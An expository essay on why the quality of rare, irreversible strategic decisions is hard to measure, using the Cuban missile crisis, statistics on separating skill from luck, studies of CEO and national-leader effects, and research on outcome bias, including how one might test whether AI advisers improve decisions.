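# Measuring the quality of strategic decisions that are rare and cannot be replayed

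## What a good decision is, and what stands in the way of measuring it

A strategic decision is a high-stakes choice that a leader rarely faces, cannot easily reverse, and will not face again in the same circumstances. Examples include going to war and merging two large companies. The quality of the decision is how good the choice was given what the leader could know and do at the time, regardless of the outcome. There is no settled method for measuring this quality, and the lack of one has begun to matter more as governments try out AI systems as advisers.

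John F. Kennedy's handling of the Cuban missile crisis is well documented, but the verdict on it is still in dispute. In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy's advisers, the ExComm, debated bombing the sites or invading the island. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, the United States promised publicly not to invade Cuba and secretly to remove its own missiles from Turkey. Bernstein, in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, recounts that this was accepted as Kennedy's finest hour for about 25 years. Then recordings of the meetings came out, and Bernstein found the discussion in them poor. Sherwin (2012), in *One Step from Nuclear War*, concluded that "good luck substituted for good information and good judgment".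 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, came to much the same view: "It was luck that prevented nuclear war" (quoted in RealClearPublicAffairs, 2022). By contrast, an article in TIME presents Kennedy's resistance to his generals as a "cardinal lesson in presidential leadership".

The verdict on the decision changed as people learned more about how Kennedy and his advisers had reached it, although the result was still that the missiles left and no war came. The verdict could not have changed in this way if a good decision were simply one with a good result.

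Even what someone "could know" is open to argument. Washington did not know that the Soviets had also shipped 104 short-range nuclear warheads to Cuba for use against an invading army. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, does not accept this as an excuse for those who recommended invasion. On 26 October the director of the CIA showed Kennedy a photograph of a Soviet rocket launcher in Cuba and noted that such weapons could carry nuclear warheads, but nobody followed up.

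### Process and result

According to Schroders' *Distinguishing between skill and luck in investment*, the behavioural scientists J. Edward Russo and Paul Schoemaker first promoted a two-by-two table that sorts decisions by process and result. The missile crisis appears in the table twice, because the two camps of historians disagree about whether the decision process was good.

| | Good result | Bad result |
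|---|---|---|
| **Good process** | Earned success: the missile crisis as Kennedy's aides told it | Bad luck: a poker player makes the bet with the better odds and loses the hand |
| **Bad process** | Dumb luck: the ExComm's deliberations as Sherwin tells them | Earned failure: the Bay of Pigs landing of 1961, a plan to overthrow Fidel Castro whose faulty assumptions Kennedy did not challenge |

The decision-making blog Farnam Street suggests that dumb luck may be the worst of the four combinations of process and outcome, since people who win that way conclude that they deserved to and go on deciding badly. An outsider can usually see whether the outcome was good but has to investigate whether the process was. The judgment of the process can also depend partly on whose process is under review. Sherwin faults the ExComm but credits Kennedy himself with insisting on a way out that Khrushchev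 could accept.

### Noise, delay and the missing counterfactual

Noise is everything that affects the result but that the decision-maker did not choose. On 27 October a Soviet battery in Cuba shot down an American spy plane and killed its pilot. Khrushchev had forbidden this, but a deputy commander on the island gave the order while his superior was out. Meanwhile, the captain of a Soviet submarine, B-59, believed that the American ships forcing him to surface were attacking, and went to launch a nuclear torpedo. In Sherwin's account he came within seconds of doing it. Morgan, drawing on later research, thinks it was less close, because an officer carrying signalling equipment briefly blocked the ladder and a senior officer used the time to calm the captain down. On either account, Kennedy's decision would have been the same if the ladder had been clear.

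Poker players are used to good decisions turning out badly. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide for managers, explains that the right play in poker is the one most likely to win, even if the chance is only 51%. That play loses 49 times in 100, and a player who abandoned it after a loss would do worse over a long evening. Players call the mistake of judging a decision by its result "resulting", and psychologists call it outcome bias. A president may face only one nuclear crisis, so luck can't even out as it does over many hands of poker.

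The facts about a decision and its consequences can both take years to emerge. American officials learned about the short-range warheads only in 1992, when a Soviet general mentioned them at a conference in Havana, and the bargain over the missiles in Turkey stayed secret for about 25 years. Bernstein wonders whether Lyndon Johnson, Kennedy's successor, would have negotiated more readily over Vietnam had he known that Kennedy, famous for his toughness, had made a trade. This is conjecture, but if it is right, some of the harm done by the Vietnam war should count against a decision about Cuba. Anyone who judges a decision by its results has to choose a date to stop counting them, and that choice can change the judgment.

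The counterfactual is what would have happened had the leader chosen differently. If Khrushchev had not settled, Kennedy meant to order air strikes and an invasion, and he had told his commanders to be ready by 29 or 30 October. Morgan argues that the attack would probably have led to the use of nuclear weapons. Soviet troops had placed three missiles with Hiroshima-sized warheads near the American base at Guantánamo, and a lieutenant with a couple of technicians could have fired them. The blockade looks very good compared with that outcome, but worse compared with a private approach to Khrushchev, which the former ambassador Charles Bohlen urged on 18 October and the ExComm passed over. Much of Bernstein's criticism rests on the second comparison. Neither alternative happened, so historians who rank the blockade above or below them are relying on argument.

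In statistical notation, Y(1) is the result if the leader takes option 1 and Y(0) is the result if the leader takes option 0, with higher numbers for better results. If option 1 is the blockade and option 0 the air strike, the difference Kennedy's choice made is Y(1) − Y(0). Kennedy chose the blockade, so we can observe Y(1) but never Y(0). If he had bombed the sites, we could observe only Y(0).

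Decision quality, as defined above, depends on how the options compared in expectation, given the information available in October 1962. This means comparing the average of Y(1) over all the ways the blockade might have gone with the same average for the air strike. An observer who could watch both histories would see only one of the possible outcomes of each option, so both numbers together would still not be enough to measure decision quality.

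### Whether AI help improved a decision

It is even harder to measure whether an AI adviser helped. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) defines the problem formally. D(1) is the decision a person makes with the AI's advice, D(0) is the decision the same person would make without it, and Y is the outcome of a decision. If the advice affects the world only through the decision, the gain from the AI is Y(D(1)) − Y(D(0)).

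The first term can be observed once the outcome is known. The second contains two unknowns: what the leader would have chosen alone, and what that choice would have led to. Suppose a president consults an AI system in some future crisis, orders a blockade and gets a peaceful settlement. If she would have ordered the blockade anyway, the AI added nothing, however good its memo was. If she would have bombed, the AI's contribution is the difference between the settlement and whatever the bombing would have led to. Her staff could mostly establish what she would have chosen by writing down her choice before she sees the advice, but they have no comparable way to establish what that choice would have led to.

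With enough similar cases, researchers can compare the quality of decisions even though they never see what the rejected option would have led to. Ben-Michael and colleagues studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature or to demand cash. When the judge demands cash, nobody finds out how that person would have behaved after release on a signature, a gap that statisticians call the selective labels problem. The researchers gave the judge an algorithm's recommendation in a randomly chosen part of the hearings. This let them estimate the difference in error rates with and without the advice, though not either error rate separately. Over roughly 1,900 hearings, the judge agreed with the algorithm about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing its recommendation, but the researchers found no significant improvement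 in decision quality. Measuring only the advice's influence would therefore not have shown whether it improved the decisions. No head of government faces enough comparable crises to use this method, which needs hundreds of cases.

### Three ways to evaluate, and four parts of a good decision

Outcome-based evaluation means judging a decision or an adviser by what happened afterwards. It requires no theory of how people should decide, but all three obstacles apply to it.

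Process-based evaluation judges a decision by how the leader reached it, including the options, evidence, probabilities and trade-offs considered. An evaluator can begin the same day the decision is made. But showing that the favoured process leads to better results requires looking at results. The National Academies quote management writers who consider outcomes "irrelevant as a measure of decision quality". That view is partly right for a single decision but goes too far as a general rule. A poker player, for example, trusts a play with a 51% chance of winning because it wins more often than it loses over many hands.

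The remaining option is to score a proxy task in place of judgment that nobody can score. The most common proxy is forecasting world events. Proxy tasks produce many scores quickly, but people disagree about how much can be learned from them about decisions.

A process-based evaluation needs some account of what a good process contains. The guide from the National Academies gives four components:

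- Factual competence: the decision-maker has understood the relevant information, and the resulting picture matches how the world works.
- Value competence: the decision fits the values of the decision-maker, or of the organisation for which he or she decides.
- Practicality: the decision comes at the right time, and the people whose acceptance it needs can accept it.
- Adaptivity: the decision-maker can change course as facts, values or practical conditions change.

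The guide draws on cognitive science and on the experience of transportation agency executives, so applying it to questions of war and peace assumes that it fits them. Kennedy's 1962 blockade of Cuba scores well on adaptivity, because he could still bomb the sites later but could not have taken back an air strike. Factual competence is harder to score. The CIA estimated that there were 10,000 to 12,000 Soviet troops in Cuba when there were more than 40,000. A reviewer who checks Kennedy's beliefs against the truth will mark him down for that. One who checks them against the evidence he had may not, and only this second reviewer is measuring decision quality in the sense used above. Value competence raises the question of whose values count, because a decision can match its maker's values and still be criticized for neglecting other people. Bernstein notes that nobody at the top of the American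 government explicitly asked what the president owed to people in other countries whom a nuclear war would have killed.

### Why the question is pressing

Leaders use judgments of past decisions to guide new ones. In October 2002, as George W. Bush prepared to invade Iraq, he used the Cuban missile crisis to argue for striking first, according to Kornbluh. That same month, former Kennedy aides were in Havana discussing the lessons of the crisis, which Kennedy had settled without an attack.

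AI has added a second reason. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) reports that military and diplomatic organisations are exploring language models (AI systems trained on text that answer questions and give advice) for analysis, planning and decision support, but that there are few public ways to check whether their advice is good. The paper attributes the difficulty of checking to three features of foreign policy.

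The first difficulty is representation. A board game has a fixed set of positions and legal moves, whereas a diplomat can propose almost anything, and states can negotiate away the institutions that enforce the rules. The second is inference. Governments hide their preferences and deliberately misstate them, so the evaluator often lacks a true answer to compare with the model's. The third is specification. A government wants several things at once, such as security, legitimacy and its own political survival, and any single definition of success is partly a political choice. Kennedy wanted the missiles out of Cuba, but he also had to hold an alliance together and faced midterm elections in November.

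To find out how much research addresses this, Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 records dated from 2018 to 22 April 2026, mostly titles and abstracts from AI conferences and the literature on AI governance. They matched search terms first, then had a language model classify 1,370 records, and checked the closest matches by hand. The model classified 413 as broadly relevant, most of them about cyber operations, online influence campaigns or generic negotiation. Twelve dealt directly with statecraft. Seven of those tested AI systems on the games Diplomacy and Civilization, and five covered real-world foreign policy. Judging by their titles, those five concern the behavior, bias and safety of AI models. None appears to examine whether a leader decides better with an AI system than without one.

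The figure of twelve may be too low. The language model found no direct study in a sample of 500 records that the search terms had rejected. Even if that sample was random, the true miss rate could be as high as about 0.6%, which across nearly 80,000 records could mean several hundred missed papers. More reassuringly, the search terms caught all 17 relevant papers that the researchers already knew of, and it still seems safe to conclude that direct studies are scarce. Pozniak and Sania also acknowledge that the screen could not cover classified work, and governments may be testing these systems in secret.

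They propose testing a model on bounded pieces of foreign policy work rather than asking whether it is good at foreign policy in general. They suggest five: mapping the actors and their constraints, spotting signs of escalation, generating options, reviewing draft language, and monitoring whether parties keep an agreement. For each, the evaluator would specify the task, the human's role, and which parts experts must judge or nobody can settle. Where possible, the evaluator would compare people alone, the model alone, and the two together. A reviewer can check right away whether the model cited its evidence faithfully.

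This is a sensible way to get measurements where there are almost none, but the pieces are proxy tasks, and people still have to put them back together. Pozniak and Sania would score a list of options partly on whether it includes courses that avoid escalation. The ExComm would probably have lost marks on that test for giving so little attention to secret diplomacy. The test would not have covered Kennedy's choice among the options he did have.

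## How many decisions it takes to tell skill from luck

Suppose a head of government wants to know whether an adviser is skilled. Each decision has two options, and afterwards everyone agrees which one was right. An adviser with no skill picks the right option half the time, and a skilled one picks it 60% of the time. The results are independent, so getting one decision right doesn't make the next more likely to be right. Strategic decisions rarely meet these conditions, and most departures from them make the task harder, so the numbers below are optimistic.

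### Testing one adviser

The adviser takes a position on 20 decisions. To guard against luck, the evaluator sets a pass mark that an unskilled adviser would reach less than 5% of the time, the customary limit. An adviser who chose each position by coin toss would be right at least 14 times about 5.8% of the time, which is too often, and at least 15 times about 2.1% of the time, so the pass mark is 15.

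The skilled adviser gets 12 right on average and reaches 15 only 12.6% of the time. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size, so this test has a power of 12.6%.

A longer record helps because luck evens out, but it does so slowly. The share of right answers that a coin produces over n decisions has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. That is 11 percentage points for 20 decisions, slightly more than the skilled adviser's whole advantage. Researchers usually aim for a power of 80%, and the number of decisions this takes is roughly

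n = ((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × 0.49) / 0.10)² ≈ 153.

Here 0.10 is the adviser's advantage, and 0.5 and 0.49 are the standard deviations of a single result for the unskilled and the skilled adviser. The figure 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on lucky passes, and 0.842 from the 80% power. At three such decisions a year, the test would take 51 years.

Even an adviser who passes may not be skilled. That depends on how common skill is to begin with. Suppose one adviser in ten has it, and 1,000 advisers take the 20-decision test. Of the 100 skilled advisers, about 12.6 pass. Of the 900 unskilled ones, about 18.6 pass by luck. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, divides the skilled passes by all the passes:

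P(skilled | pass) = (0.1 × 0.126) / (0.1 × 0.126 + 0.9 × 0.0207) ≈ 40%.

A leader who hires someone for passing the test has therefore probably hired someone who was lucky rather than skilled. Failing is even less informative, since it lowers the probability of skill only from 10% to 9%. With 153 decisions, about 80 skilled and 45 unskilled advisers would pass, so the probability that someone who passed was skilled would rise to 64%.

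### Measuring help from an AI system

To find out whether an AI system improves decisions, an evaluator has to compare decisions made with and without it. Luck affects the results in both groups, and the test also has to allow for the possibility that the advice does harm. If leaders are right 60% of the time with AI help and 50% without it, the evaluator needs about 388 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

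That calculation assumes a large effect on the average decision. If the AI changes only one choice in five, and those choices come out right 10 percentage points more often than they would have, the gap over all decisions is only 2 points. The number of decisions needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so a gap one-fifth as large takes about 25 times as many decisions, or roughly 9,800 per group.

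In the Wisconsin bail hearings, the judge agreed with the algorithm 5.6 percentage points more often when shown its advice. If the advice changed that share of decisions, and each again gained 10 points, the overall gap would be about half a point. Detecting it would take around 125,000 hearings per group, and the study had about 1,900 in total. The study also used a different measure of error, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the researchers could easily have missed a modest benefit.

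### Unequal stakes, shared causes and rare disasters

So far every decision has counted the same. A president's decisions do not, and an evaluator who cares about consequences would weight each one by its stakes. The weighted score is then noisier, because a few results dominate it. It is as noisy as a plain average over this many equal decisions:

effective number = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

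Suppose one decision carries half the stakes and 19 others share the rest equally. If the large one has a weight of 19 and the small ones have a weight of 1 each, the weights sum to 38 and their squares sum to 361 + 19 = 380. The effective number of decisions is then 38² / 380 = 3.8, even though there are 20 of them. Four equal decisions would all turn out right by luck one time in 16, so even a perfect record would not meet the 5% limit. Adding more small decisions does not help much, because the effective number cannot exceed 4 as long as one decision holds half the stakes.

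Results can also share a cause. An adviser may recommend firmness in a dozen disputes with the same rival, all because of one theory about how that rival's leader thinks. Whether most of that advice turns out well then depends on whether the theory is right. When every pair of results has a correlation of ρ, n decisions count as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 20 decisions count as 6.9 independent ones, and no number of decisions counts as more than 10.

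The risk of a rare disaster is even harder to judge, because a record can look perfect until the disaster comes. If each piece of an adviser's advice carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, he still has a 67% chance of getting through 20 decisions without one. A more careful adviser, with a 1% risk, has an 82% chance, so a clean record over 20 decisions barely separates the two. Even an adviser with a 14% risk per decision would have a clean record about one time in 20. To rule out a 1% risk with 95% confidence, an evaluator would need to see 299 decisions in a row without a catastrophe. If Sherwin is right about how close the submarine B-59 came to firing its torpedo, the Cuban blockade carried a risk of this sort, yet Kennedy would get the highest score for it if he were judged by results.

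### Looking for winners in a crowd

People often notice an adviser or a commander because of a run of successes, and by then they no longer see the many others who had no such run. In a well-known story from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked its head, General Leslie Groves, what made a general great. Groves answered that a great general was one who had won five battles in a row, and that about three generals in a hundred had done so. Fermi replied that if each battle is an even chance, the probability of winning five in a row is 1/2⁵, or 1 in 32, which is also about three in a hundred.

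The story is poorly sourced, so it is safer to treat it as a parable. *Theory of aces*, by Simkin and Roychowdhury, credits it to *Out of the Crisis*, a 1986 book by the management writer W. Edwards Deming, published about four decades after the conversation would have taken place. The arithmetic also requires the opposing armies to be about equally strong. The short version leaves out this condition, but *Copied citations create renowned papers?*, a paper on scientific fame, includes it.

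Even on Fermi's terms, the match between the two numbers does not prove that the winners were merely lucky. If one general in ten won 60% of his battles and the rest won half, about 22% of those with five straight wins would belong to the skilled tenth, so five wins would be real but weak evidence of skill.

The number of advisers tested also matters. If 50 unskilled advisers each take the 20-decision test, the probability that at least one passes is about 65%. Raising the pass mark to 18 brings that back under 5%, but a skilled adviser reaches 18 only about 0.4% of the time. Researchers who test many forecasters at once face the same trade-off.

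Simkin and Roychowdhury applied Fermi's reasoning to the 2,894 German fighter pilots of the First World War. The most successful, Manfred von Richthofen, the "Red Baron", had 80 credited victories. Together, the pilots had 6,759 victories and 810 defeats (deaths and captures), so they lost about 10.7% of the fights that ended in a victory or a defeat. If every pilot had faced that same risk, each would have had about a 1 in 8,500 chance of winning 80 fights in a row, and there would have been a 29% chance that at least one of them would do it.

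The pilots were not all alike. About 25% lost their first decisive fight, but only 7% of those who survived to a fifth lost that one. Weaker pilots had died early, and the survivors may have learned. Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated Richthofen's risk of losing at 2.5% per fight, which put him in the top 27% of pilots. They concluded that the top scores were mostly luck. That somewhat understates the role of skill, since his risk was a tenth of the average in a first fight. But several hundred other pilots were probably about as good as Richthofen, and his score alone could not show that he was better than they were.

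### How much of a chief executive's record is luck

There are many chief executives (CEOs), and their companies publish results every year, so researchers have more data on them than on presidents. The usual measure is return on assets, a company's profit as a percentage of what it owns. Researchers calculate how much of the variation in return on assets they can explain by the calendar year, then how much more they can explain by adding the industry, the firm, and finally the CEO. Most estimates put this last addition, called the "CEO effect", near 15% of the variation.

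Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, tested how much of the CEO effect, the share of variation in firms' results attributed to their CEOs, could come from luck. In data on about 1,400 large American firms from 1993 to 2012, he found a CEO effect of 17.7%. He then replaced the firms' results with random numbers that had the same average and spread, kept the CEOs and their dates in office, and repeated the analysis 100 times. No CEO could have influenced these numbers, yet the CEO effect averaged 13.3%. Fitza concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% was clearly distinguishable from chance.

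Random numbers can produce a CEO effect because CEOs do not serve for long. The average of five or six random numbers rarely equals the firm's long-run average, and the method counts the difference as the CEO's effect. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated the exercise with 20,348 random yearly results for 3,627 CEOs at 1,399 firms. After fitting an average for each firm, the method needs 2,228 more to give each CEO a separate one. Those extra averages should account for about 11% of the variation in random results (2,228 divided by 20,348), and Quigley and Graffin got 11.0%.

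They argued that Fitza had used the wrong method to correct for chance. They used adjusted R-squared, a standard correction that subtracts the fit extra variables would produce by chance. They also used a multilevel model, which estimates how much CEOs differ as a group instead of fitting each one separately. With either method, the CEO effect nearly disappears in random data but remains large in real data.

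| Method | CEO effect in real data | CEO effect in random data |
|---|---|---|
| Fitza, uncorrected | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Quigley and Graffin, uncorrected, without CEOs who served one year | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| The same, with adjusted R-squared | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| The same, with a multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

The reply seems right on this point. Year, industry and firm effects explain some of the variation in the real data, whereas all the variation in the random data is noise. The CEO terms therefore have less noise to fit in the real data, so subtracting the full 13.3% removes too much.

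Quigley and Graffin concede that they have not dealt with luck that lasts for a CEO's whole time in office, such as the recall of faulty ignition switches that Mary Barra inherited when she took over General Motors. They expect such luck to cancel out, since it should hide good performance as often as it imitates it. It does cancel out in an average, but the CEO effect measures how widely results vary between CEOs. Luck unrelated to skill increases that variation even when as many CEOs are lucky as unlucky, so it makes the CEO effect look larger than it is. Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, answered that even with more advanced methods, the CEO effect is hard to tell from chance once the assumptions about chance are more realistic.

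Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, designed a test of leaders' influence that accounts for runs of good and bad years. They keep each leader's term intact but shuffle the order of the terms within each firm or country, then check whether the real order fits the results better than the shuffled orders do. A boom unrelated to the leader improves the fit of the real and shuffled orders equally, on average. They found little evidence that CEOs influence their firms' performance, but clear effects for sports coaches and strong evidence that national leaders affect economic growth, especially in autocracies. Swapping two leaders who served equally long does not change the fit, so the test may miss some real effects among CEOs.

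### National leaders and economic growth

Showing that leaders matter as a group is much easier than showing which of them were good. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to identify which leaders were good for economic growth. They removed the growth per person that all countries in a region shared in a given year, then treated the rest of each country's growth as the sum of a leader effect, a lasting country effect and yearly noise.

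To test different ways of rating leaders, they simulated leaders whose true effects on growth they knew. The leader effects had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points of annual growth, the country effects 1 point and the yearly noise 5 points, figures close to those in real data. Rating leaders by average growth in office typically missed the true effect by 3.22 points. Assuming that all leaders were equally good was more accurate, typically missing by 1.5 points.

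Their own method compares growth under a leader with growth under others in the same country, then credits the leader with only part of the difference. After T years in office, using their average figure for how well the comparison removes the country effect, that part is approximately

1.5² / (1.5² + 0.43 + 5²/T),

where 0.43 stands for the country effect that remains. For a four-year term it comes to about 0.25. A leader whose four years saw growth 3 points above what the comparison predicts therefore gets credit for about 0.75 points. The 95% range around that estimate runs from −1.8 to +3.3, so the leader may well have been bad for growth. Overall this method missed by 1.28 points in the simulation, a modest improvement on treating everyone as equal.

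Easterly and Pennings then applied it to real growth data from 1951 to 2014. Of about 650 leaders who had served at least three years, they could distinguish the effects of only about 45 from zero. Growth over a short term is too noisy, and a very long term leaves too little growth under other leaders to show how the country would have done without that one. In the version published in 2025, they calculated the uncertainty more robustly and again found few leaders who stood out.

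Several of the leaders who did stand out were surprises. Seretse Khama, the first president of Botswana, had the largest significant positive effect, which fits his reputation. Raoul Cédras, a largely forgotten general who overthrew Haiti's elected president and brought on foreign sanctions that crippled the economy, had the largest negative one. Autocrats were no more likely than democratic leaders to stand out, because growth in autocracies is noisier. Rizio and Skali (2020) studied autocrats from 1858 to 2010 and likewise concluded that they do not deliver growth. The list of names often changed when Easterly and Pennings switched to other sources of growth data.

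Skill is also relatively easy to detect in growth figures, which are available every year and reflect many decisions at once. A leader's choices about war and peace may produce only a handful of results in a career.

### Why the best record may not belong to the best adviser

Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, argue that at the very top, a better record can fail to make skill more likely. They start from the finding that noise and self-reinforcing success, where one win makes the next easier, weaken the link between performance and ability. Both can also produce extreme results that skill alone would almost never produce.

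Suppose a group of advisers each make 20 recommendations. Ninety are skilled, judge each decision separately and are right 60% of the time. The other 10 are gamblers who each base all their recommendations on a single theory that has an even chance of being true, so they get either everything right or everything wrong. About 11 of the skilled advisers will get 15 or more right, but the chance that even one of them gets all 20 is about 1 in 300. Around five of the gamblers will have perfect records. A leader choosing from this group should prefer someone with 16 right answers to someone with 20, who is almost certainly a gambler.

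How much this matters depends on how many gamblers there are and how strongly their results are correlated. If everyone's results were independent, a higher score would always be better evidence of skill. An evaluator cannot tell from the score alone whether an adviser's recommendations all rested on one idea, and so has to look at how the adviser reached them. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) found a related reversal in a model of repeated selection, where the average skill of the survivors can first rise and then fall.

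### Taking luck out of the score

Evaluators need fewer decisions if they remove some of the noise. One way is a paired comparison, in which two people or methods face the same case. Bridge tournaments do this by giving every table the same cards, so that nobody wins merely by holding a better hand.

Suppose AI advice changes one in five of a leader's choices. Pairing reduces the number of decisions needed to detect whether the advice helps. The leader writes down a choice before seeing the advice and another afterwards, and the evaluator sets aside the four in five cases where the two match. If the revised choice is right in 55% of the remaining cases and the original in 45%, detecting the improvement takes about 780 changed choices, or 3,900 decisions in all. Comparing separate groups with and without advice would take about 19,600 decisions in total. Pairing does require the evaluator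 to know whether the discarded choice would have been right, which is easy for a yes-or-no forecast because one answer must be right if the other is wrong. But if the choice was between a blockade and an air strike, the result of one doesn't show how the other would have turned out, since both could have ended well or both badly.

Another way is to estimate the luck in each result and subtract it. Suppose two poker players have each bet $100 with one card to come, and one of them wins with 80% of the remaining cards. Her expected gain is 0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $100 = $60. If the wrong card falls, she loses $100, which is $160 less than expected. That $160 is bad luck, so adding it back gives her a score of +$60. If the right card falls, she wins $100, and subtracting $40 of good luck gives the same score.

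AIVAT, a method for evaluating poker players and programs, extends this to a whole hand. After each card is dealt, it takes an estimate of the value of the player's position and subtracts the average of that estimate over all the cards that could have been dealt. It does the same for the moves of any player whose strategy is known, such as a computer program that bluffs at random with set probabilities. These corrections average out to zero even if the estimates are crude, so they favour nobody in the long run. Better estimates remove more of the noise.

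The guarantee depends on knowing every card that could have fallen and how likely each was. In poker, both are known. Nobody has a comparable list of what might have happened aboard B-59, or the odds that a Soviet deputy commander would order his battery to fire on an American plane. An analyst could guess, but the score would then depend on the guesses. Suppose a peaceful settlement is worth +10 and a nuclear war −1,000. The blockade's expected value is about zero if the analyst thinks it carried a 1% risk of war, and −293 if the analyst thinks the risk was 30%. Subtracting luck would change Kennedy's score from +10 to one of those two numbers, but it wouldn't help settle how dangerous the blockade was.

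## Expert reviewers, and what knowing the outcome does to them

A single outcome is weak evidence of a decision's quality, so organisations often ask experts to read the record and judge the decision directly. Hospitals do this after a death in surgery, and historians do something similar when they assess a president. A retrospective review can assess a single decision without waiting for a long track record. But reviewers usually know how the decision turned out, and psychologists have found that this knowledge changes their ratings even when it should not.

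### How a review works

Someone has to choose which decisions to review, and failures attract most of the attention. Baron and Hershey (1988) remark in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* that governments do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. Suppose a government makes 100 decisions, 80 good and 20 bad, and that 20% of the good decisions and 40% of the bad ones fail. That produces 16 failures from good decisions and 8 from bad ones. Reviewers who see only the failures will find that a third of the decisions were bad, when the true share is a fifth. They will also miss the 12 bad decisions that happened to work. Drawing cases at random from all 100 avoids both problems.

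Next, somebody assembles a file for each case. Ideally it contains what the decision-maker knew, the available options and the reasons for the choice, and nothing learned later. The reviewers then rate the decision on a scale. Baron and Hershey's ran from 3 ("clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable") through 0 (the decision and its opposite are equally good) to −3 ("incorrect and inexcusable"). Other scales score each step of the decision process separately.

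At least two reviewers should rate each case without consulting each other, so that the organiser can check how far they agree. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which they give the same answer, but two reviewers sorting decisions into sound and unsound will agree on some of them by chance.

| | Reviewer B: sound | Reviewer B: unsound |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A: sound** | 14 | 2 |
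| **Reviewer A: unsound** | 2 | 2 |

They agree on 16 of the 20, or 80%. But each of them calls 80% of the decisions sound, and two people who handed out labels at random in those proportions would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is the share of the possible improvement on chance that the reviewers achieved:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38.

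A kappa of 0 means the reviewers agreed as often as they would by chance, and 1 means they agreed perfectly. If each reviewer had called half the decisions sound, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. For scales with many steps, weighted kappa counts ratings that are close but not identical as partial agreement.

A high kappa doesn't mean that the reviewers are right. Two reviewers who called every success sound and every failure unsound would have a kappa of 1, even if neither had read the file.

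### The same decision with two endings

Baron and Hershey tested whether people rate a decision by its outcome when they already know everything the decision-maker knew. They asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision twice, far apart in the list, once after reading that the man recovered and once after reading that he died.

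Across all the pairs, the students rated the decision 0.70 points higher when it ended well. They rated the success higher in 44% of pairs and the failure higher in 9%. The ratings were equal in the remaining pairs, and many students said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) removed that problem by showing each person only one ending. They registered their plan in advance and gave the bypass case to 692 people online. They found a larger gap than in the original study.

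| Decision | Rating after success | Rating after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Heart surgery, physician decides (Baron and Hershey) | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Heart surgery, patient decides (Baron and Hershey) | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Liver surgery, physician decides (Baron and Hershey) | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Liver surgery, patient decides (Baron and Hershey) | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| Heart surgery, physician decides (Aiyer and colleagues) | 1.81 | 0.45 |
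| Heart surgery, patient decides (Aiyer and colleagues) | 1.76 | 0.90 |

Psychologists often express such gaps as Cohen's d, the difference divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. In the replication, d was 1.10 for the physician's decision and 0.77 for the patient's. Values above 0.8 conventionally count as large. Participants rated the physician and the patient about equally after a success, but rated the physician more harshly after a failure. The physician is probably the closer comparison to a head of government, who also decides on other people's behalf.

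Ratings of the physician also varied more after a failure (standard deviation 1.55) than after a success (0.84), so reviewers may agree less about a failed decision even when they have identical files. The replication used only one scenario. It also had no group that saw the case without an ending, so it can't show whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both.

### Whether people think outcomes should count

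The two studies differ sharply on what people believe about their own ratings. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in their first experiment whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven who said no still showed a significant bias. Four of the eight said they had not taken the outcome into account, but all four had done so.

In the replication, by contrast, most people thought that outcomes should count. Only 44 said that they definitely or probably should not. Those 44 still rated decisions that succeeded higher than decisions that failed (1.71 versus 0.96, d = 0.64), although with so few people the true effect could be from about 0.2 to 1.1. The question came after the rating, so some participants may have been defending an answer they had already given. Even so, some people seem to show outcome bias without noticing that they are breaking their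 own rule, while others show it because they think outcomes should count. Reminding the second group to judge only the decision may not change their minds.

### Gambles and rejected options

Readers of the surgery cases might suspect that the physician knew something they weren't told, so Baron and Hershey repeated the test with gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where there was nothing more to know. In one case, a man chose between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

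In some versions, he took the $200 and then learned what the gamble would have paid. People rated this choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Similarly, if historians somehow learned how an air strike on Cuba would have gone, they would know more about the options, but the news would probably also bias their ratings of Kennedy's reasoning.

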